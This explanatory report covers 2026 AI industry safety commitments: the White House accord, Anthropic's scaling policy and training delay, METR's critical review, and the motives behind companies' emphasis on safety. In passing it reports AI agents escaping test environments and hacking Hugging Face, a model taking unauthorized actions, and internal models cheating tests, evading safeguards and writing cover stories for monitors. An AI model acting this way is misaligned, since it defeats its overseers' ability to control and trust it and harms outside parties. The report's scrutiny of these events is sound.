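| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's embedded evaluators | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Technical experts at an industry-funded body | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| When | Before release | Continuously, including during training | During training and after deployment |
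| If they find a serious risk | The body can coordinate a slowdown | They report it | The company fixes it |
| Government's role | Oversees the body | None in Anthropic's own commitment | Signed the accord but does not enforce it |

### The case for letting companies police themselves

Vice President JD Vance told reporters and executives that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. He presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself, and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility"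 for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

Speed is a good argument for this approach. The companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, and Congress would have struggled to pass a serious law in 17 months. Trump also got Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the same accord as Anthropic. Neither Meta nor xAI had met every part of the Seoul commitments by the deadline, so outsiders have reason to ask about their controls.

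The companies also have a commercial reason to be safe. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang made a similar point, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned."

The commercial argument holds for harms that customers notice, but it is much weaker when the damage falls on somebody else, because customers then have much less reason to leave. The July attack, for example, hit Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's own customers.

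### The case against it

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made the main objection before the accord existed. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds, which is useful, but it can't fine Anthropic.

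The objection is stronger against the accord. If an auditor finds a problem that will take two months to fix, and each month's delay costs the company $500 million in sales, releasing the model anyway saves the company $1 billion. The only deterrent the accord adds is embarrassment, and perhaps not even that, because the auditor reports to the company's own board.

Karpf also doubts that people who profit from AI can be trusted to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that it was not great enough to delay the share sale.

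A delayed share sale would be a poor measure of concern, though. OpenAI delayed its own, and Altman explained that the company wanted to "make confident safety decisions" first. But according to Basu, it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a company under pressure from private investors still has reasons to hurry. Karpf's argument about penalties is better because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

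Amodei did not treat the accord as sufficient either. After signing, he stressed to reporters that it was only "a start".

### What the signatories had done by December

Anthropic was the first to keep its September promise, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors followed in mid-November.

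Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the accord had advocated "similar steps across the industry". The steps are similar, but the accord's wording is looser. A company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year, whereas embedded evaluators are there all the time. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators on September 12, more than two weeks before they signed the accord, so the accord deserves little credit for what they did afterwards.

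The accord could add more at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, whose leaders had made no such promise. But because the reports go to each company's board, a company could set up all four layers or none, and the public might not find out until something went wrong. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include embedded evaluators.

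## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, a commitment that the White House accord leaves out. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. In November 2026, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although its policy no longer required a pause.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

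The policy covered catastrophes, meaning events in which an AI model directly causes something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs:

| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
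| ASL-2 (Claude 2, the current model in 2023) | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapon information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, refusal training, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive alone | Security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive for governments, plus attacks by experts before release |
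| ASL-4 | Left open, with a guess that such models might be the main national security risk in an area like cyberattacks | Left open |

Some safeguards applied to releasing a model and others to merely having one, because a thief who stole a dangerous model could use it without the company's filters. So Anthropic had to improve its security before training a more dangerous model, even one it never planned to sell.

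Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

To know when to stop, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to trigger at about a sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested just below 100 would not trigger the test, but it would be tested again just below 400, when Anthropic could still stop well short of 600.

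If a test triggered and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a better test and continue. Otherwise training would stay paused until the security was in place. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

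Anthropic allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

An obvious weakness of the promise was that Anthropic wrote the tests and judged the results, and no outsider could force it to stop. Anthropic could also change the policy with only its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

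### Changes before 2026

In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it loosened some details of the policy. It removed the fixed margin, because it thought nobody could yet measure one reliably, and allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

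In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next AI Safety Level (ASL) in advance. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

These changes left the main promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and reports that it had the resources to implement the ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards for higher levels would have been much harder to implement.

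### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end.
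- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others kept going without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

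The security argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic may well be unable to protect a model from a determined government, but it can always decline to train that model, as it had promised. The real obstacle is that declining would let rivals get ahead. That may be a good reason not to pause, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic ruled out nearly the same excuse.

### What replaced it

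The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that it would grade itself on but did not regard as hard commitments. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models were and whether the benefits justified the risk. In some cases an outside expert would have to review the report. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

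Anthropic kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models it judges "highly capable", which roughly means able to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

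Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and a promise would matter most. Anthropic also decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and in November it decided its newest models had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research.

On April 2, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Every company is free to do that, so the clarification did not create any new obligation for Anthropic.

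According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy. But a promise to stop at a dangerous level means little if the company can withdraw it before reaching that level, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Admitting that it might not keep the promise was better than pretending it would. The withdrawal is still some of the strongest evidence that Anthropic had not shifted its priorities from capability to safe operation, because the company gave up a safety commitment when it expected it to become burdensome.

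### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic first paused some training that summer, after safety incidents involving its own models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system to block attempts to escape from tests. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

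Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The next delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. On November 30 he announced several measures in his second essay on pacing:

| Measure | What it holds back | What can continue |
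|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November to at least January | Smaller-scale research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Sales of existing models |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Limited use and testing |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Capabilities research with older models |

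Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the passages it quotes from the essay discuss the release pause separately, and that pause has no end date. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models.

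Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are better evidence than new hiring would be, because they take people away from improving capabilities. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic published the size of the teams before and after.

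Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and built computing clusters with very limited access, to make its models harder to steal. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

### How much six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

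The AI Futures Project instead estimated how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, and got a much smaller number. Lifland reports that the group's model gives a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that other research continues during the delay. If all work stopped for 42 days, everything would arrive about 42 days late. But if researchers keep improving their methods, they can use the improvements when training starts in January, and the resulting model may be better than one started in November.

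Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with later research. If that help would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. These numbers are illustrative, not the forecasters' inputs. If the new model would speed up research by 25%, the same delay would set research back about ten days, so the loss also depends on how much each new model helps build the next one.

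The forecast covers only the training delay. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models could slow progress further, and so could the 14-day wait. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

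So a two-week wait could do more than a six-week delay, because it applies to every new frontier model and keeps that model out of the work that would produce its successor. The delay happens only once, and existing models can still be used for research during it. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment and could drop it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

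Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company can lose customers if its product arrives six weeks late, even if the underlying science has slipped by only three days. Committing to the delay is therefore a sacrifice for the company, but it gives safety research across the industry very little extra time.

Investors did not seem worried about the cost of the delay, and Anthropic can hardly claim that it sacrificed its share price. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, after a public offering that raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating, and they could explain much of the rise.

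The delay may also have set Anthropic back little, for a reason outsiders can't see. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The outside evaluators at Anthropic could settle the question more directly if Anthropic gave them the training schedule and let them publish what they found.

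### What METR found

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared the six METR staff working inside the company to bank examiners and said its other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. CyberScoop also lists SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators.

On October 20 METR published a critical review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

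METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If models are safe mainly because they can't do much damage, they become less safe as they improve. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Anthropic therefore had good reason to delay its next model even without an incident.

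The 2023 policy addressed this problem by letting Anthropic rely on a model's limited abilities until the model triggered a test, and then requiring the right safeguards before training could continue. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic instead relies on Risk Reports to explain to readers whether its safeguards are good enough. METR's review shows that outsiders can find serious faults in such a report, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop when they do.

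### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organizers also cite the withdrawn promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The center counted over 1,000 signatures by November 24 in its newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026).

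Some of the signatories want AI to develop faster, so they presumably don't all object to Anthropic for the same reasons. The statement also doesn't settle whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Anthropic received the Midas Project's highest grade for safety frameworks in 2025, but it was only a B-, so a company could lead the industry on safety and still be unsafe.

The charge about self-improving AI is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on self-improving AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

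Amodei's essay came 12 days after the statement. Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as an attempt to address some of these concerns. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was showing that responsible practices were possible, in what he calls a "race to the top", rather than rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He also admitted that being ahead helps accelerate the field. He defended the company's record, writing that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

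Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. That fits 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise in February and delayed its next model in November. But the essay does not fully answer the accusation, because a 14-day wait only slightly slows Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI, which its critics want it to stop.

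### A promise and a voluntary delay

Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the 2023 promise, but it lost time as soon as the November delay began. The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in November 2026. A promise is more useful for predicting what they will do later, when the company has new investors to please or a rival has just overtaken it.

A good promise is also one that outsiders can check. In 2023 Anthropic published a list of dangerous abilities, with tests for them and the safeguards each level required, so people could at least argue about whether it had reached a level. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. His standard was better alignment and security, but he gave no score or list of requirements. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will struggle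 to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or decided to stop waiting.

Amodei did make one promise about stopping. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is much weaker than the 2023 promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if its safeguards weren't ready yet, even if it was sure it could eventually build them. Now it would stop only if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

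Yet in the essay Amodei also proposes something close to the old promise, as a law for every frontier company. The law could slow the industry by blocking companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security improve to match. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Such a law would remove Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise, at least as far as American rivals are concerned, because they would have to stop too.

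Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but would rather slow progress by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. Under such a limit, a company could not speed up by persuading a regulator, or itself, that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests is one reason to favor that approach, since computing use would be easier to measure than whether a model is dangerous. Companies could still get more out of the same computers, however.

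## Explanations for the emphasis on safety

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model, six companies signed the White House accord and Anthropic delayed a training run. AI companies said they were responding to the danger of their own models. Critics suspected that the companies wanted publicity, friendly rules or a good price for their shares. Others credited customers, courts, lawmakers or the companies' own employees. These explanations make different predictions about when companies act on safety and which of them act first:

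| Explanation | When companies should act | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Soon after a model gains a dangerous ability or causes an incident | Companies with the strongest models or the worst incidents |
| Customers and courts | After lawsuits or lost sales | Companies with many consumers or cautious business customers |
| Law | Shortly before a rule takes effect or looks likely to pass | Every company under the rule, at about the same time |
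| Staff and reputation | After resignations, or after a rival wins praise | Companies that most need scarce researchers |
| Self-interest | Before elections, share sales and decisions about regulation | Market leaders and companies about to sell shares |

### Models that are harder to control

Amodei and Altman both say the models themselves are the reason for caution, and many of their employees seem to agree. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

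Mills gives two reasons why control gets harder as models improve. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at passing them by cheating, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Companies have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is checking. So a company may need to do more safety work just to understand its new model as well as it understood the last one.

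Most of the events of 2026 happened in the order this explanation predicts. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview after finding that it was much better at hacking, and OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. These two companies, which had some of the strongest models and the most serious incidents, also did more than their rivals to slow down.

Danger can't explain why OpenAI used safety words almost eleven times as often in 2024 as in 2022. By Amodei's account, the models of 2023 could do little hacking and couldn't act coherently as agents, so companies were talking about dangers they expected rather than ones they had seen. Danger also doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months before it announced a model it considered too risky to release to everyone. Google and Meta also disclosed that their systems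 had escaped from tests, but they made no promise like the one Anthropic and OpenAI made about embedded evaluators.

### Customers and courts

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the former czar, David Sacks, argues that product liability and market pressure already push AI companies to be careful. Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product. Businesses can also refuse to buy agents they can't supervise, and insurers could charge careless companies more.

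The biggest legal test for OpenAI began on October 14, 2026, when eight states sued it in eight separate state courts. The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists what the states want:

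- Court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and protect users better.
- Civil penalties and damages.
- In some of the suits, limits on developing self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values.

The main charge against OpenAI is that it said its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety. Their examples include its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research and the age rating of its app. The states are therefore suing partly over safety-washing. A company that fears such a lawsuit can make its products safer or simply make fewer claims about safety. OpenAI kept making those claims, so fear of the courts probably isn't why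 it talks about safety so much.

Fear of the courts better explains OpenAI's protections for children. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and in August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media that same month, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states are using the same consumer-protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. A settlement of that size would be less than 0.1% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September. But OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits and one from British Columbia, and a court order to redesign ChatGPT could cost it more than a settlement.

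OpenAI replied that it already has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. It also said it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Lawsuits don't explain the pauses in training. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI had paused before the eight states sued. Lawsuits could become a reason for later pauses, because the states' suits cite the attack and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

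Lawsuits can seriously harm a smaller company such as Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities. In 2024 a family sued it for wrongful death, alleging that its chatbots had reinforced a child's suicidal thoughts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had settled, and courts had refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company as blaming its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

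Even so, the pressure did not give users lasting protection. Character.AI had restricted what minors could do, but it then planned to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the voluntary restrictions. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

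Bankruptcy also limits Sacks's approach. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value. Amodei worries about a botnet that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could pay. Liability works much better for ordinary harms, and the EU is about to make such cases easier to win. From December 9, 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people who sue will have to show that a defect harmed them, but not that the company was negligent.

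### Laws in force and laws that might pass

The European Commission has been able to punish developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

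The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers don't apply to the kind of work that caused the attack on Hugging Face.

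OpenAI announced its role in that attack 12 days before the Commission gained these powers. It knew the powers were coming, which may have encouraged it to be open. But Google and Meta face the same fines and did less, so the law can't explain that difference.

American state laws better explain the growing number of safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is enough to get a document published but too little to persuade a company to give up a month of sales.

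Companies may worry more about laws that don't exist yet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not passed. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

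Berkowitz mentions Sanders's proposal as the extreme alternative to rules that the industry could accept, and a company with that alternative in mind would want a milder bill to support. OpenAI soon found one in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing the bill by September 15. Altman had promised three days earlier to let such evaluators into OpenAI, so the bill would require little more of the company and would also bind its rivals.

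That makes OpenAI's support for the bill weak evidence of sacrifice, though it doesn't make the bill a bad one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Bogen also wants measurement standards, a way to tell others about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A company that lobbied for the duty to fix problems would be accepting a real constraint.

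Fear of Congress can't fully explain the emphasis on safety. Before the alarm in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test models. Rubio-Licht traces those talks to Hassabis's July essay.

### Recruits, rivals and the "race to the top"

Companies also compete for researchers, and Amodei believes this competition can make the whole industry safer, a process he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

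If he is right, Anthropic should adopt a practice first and its competitors for staff should follow. The adoption of embedded evaluators fits this pattern quite well. Anthropic promised them on the morning of September 12, OpenAI promised them that afternoon, two and a half hours later, and both had signed agreements by mid-November. But that was too little time for any recruit to have turned OpenAI down, and Altman said his company had been discussing for weeks the need to pace AI. OpenAI may have been matching a rival's good publicity, or it may have been worried about the same attack.

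Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, so outsiders can't check how often this works. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. This gives Anthropic a safety argument for building the best model, which it would also want to do for commercial reasons. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause in February is another problem for his account. It had kept that promise in place for more than two years, and one of the reasons it gave for withdrawing it was that its rivals had not followed.

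Current employees are less optimistic than Amodei. Some of Mills's sources think the control problem is fixable, while others say companies should stop training new models entirely. People inside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders only limited products based on them. Employees who understand the possible consequences of releasing these models told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several said executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks are.

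OpenAI answered that it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic is correct about internal models, since one caused most of the damage in July.

The report appeared on November 24, six days before Amodei announced the delay in training. Anthropic's reply to Mills already mentioned delays to pretraining, which suggests that the leak did not force the company to delay. Pressure from staff could still have contributed, because employees had presumably raised the same fears internally before they talked to a reporter.

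Employees have often failed to change company decisions. At OpenAI in 2024, resignations didn't save the team working on superintelligence, and the two employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 saw no new safeguards. A candidate with several job offers can choose another company, whereas an employee who complains may have shares to lose. Competition for recruits could therefore improve what a company advertises without changing the decisions its staff object to.

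### What the companies gain

In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the two companies have to gain from warning people about their own products. Burke answered that they may want to score political points before the midterm elections and make money when they sell shares to the public. Experts told Burke that the companies also seemed to want to set the terms of their own oversight.

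The companies may also benefit from changing the subject. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of extinction draws attention away from data centers, surveillance, hacking incidents and the use of AI in war. Shoker is right that these problems exist today. But hacking incidents don't belong on the list, because Amodei used OpenAI's attack as a main argument for slowing down in his September essay.

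Sacks makes the regulatory capture argument. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He thought they wanted antitrust law suspended in return, "so you can form a cartel", and product liability replaced by an approval process, and he objected to both. In July he had also accused Anthropic of trying to shut out free, open models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would discourage the American developers who build on them.

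Some critics on the left share this suspicion but disagree with the solution. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. A rule that costs $50 million a year to comply with would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that makes $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that makes $100 million. The 2026 proposals don't fit this pattern very well. The FRONTIER Act covers frontier developers and Amodei's June plan covered models above a certain size, so most start-ups would be exempt.

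The cartel accusation is harder to dismiss. If the leading companies agree on a speed, whoever is ahead stays ahead, which would benefit Anthropic. The agreement would also remove the pressure to cut corners, so it could serve both the public and the company. One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to see who enforces it and whether the companies can also use it to fix prices or divide up customers.

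Anthropic told Burke that it has called for regulation for several years, so it didn't invent this position for the share sale. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. Both companies can also say that delays cost them money. After Sacks dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, OpenAI cancelled a model and Anthropic delayed one. By his own test, that should count in their favor. Neither sacrifice was enormous, but a company that only wanted publicity could have published an essay without cancelling or delaying a model.

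The timing is also evidence against the simplest version of the self-interest argument. Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, almost four weeks after the midterm elections and 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect either the vote or the share sale. OpenAI postponed its own share sale instead of using the publicity to sell. However, Anthropic still has a share price to protect, and both companies still want to influence Congress.

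### What still rewards capability

Companies' reasons for talking about safety compete with strong reasons to build better models. Berkowitz thinks most people realize that too much money is at stake to stop, and that the choice may be between historic riches and slightly smaller ones. Many of the rewards also go to whichever company builds a better model first, because that model attracts customers and helps build its successor.

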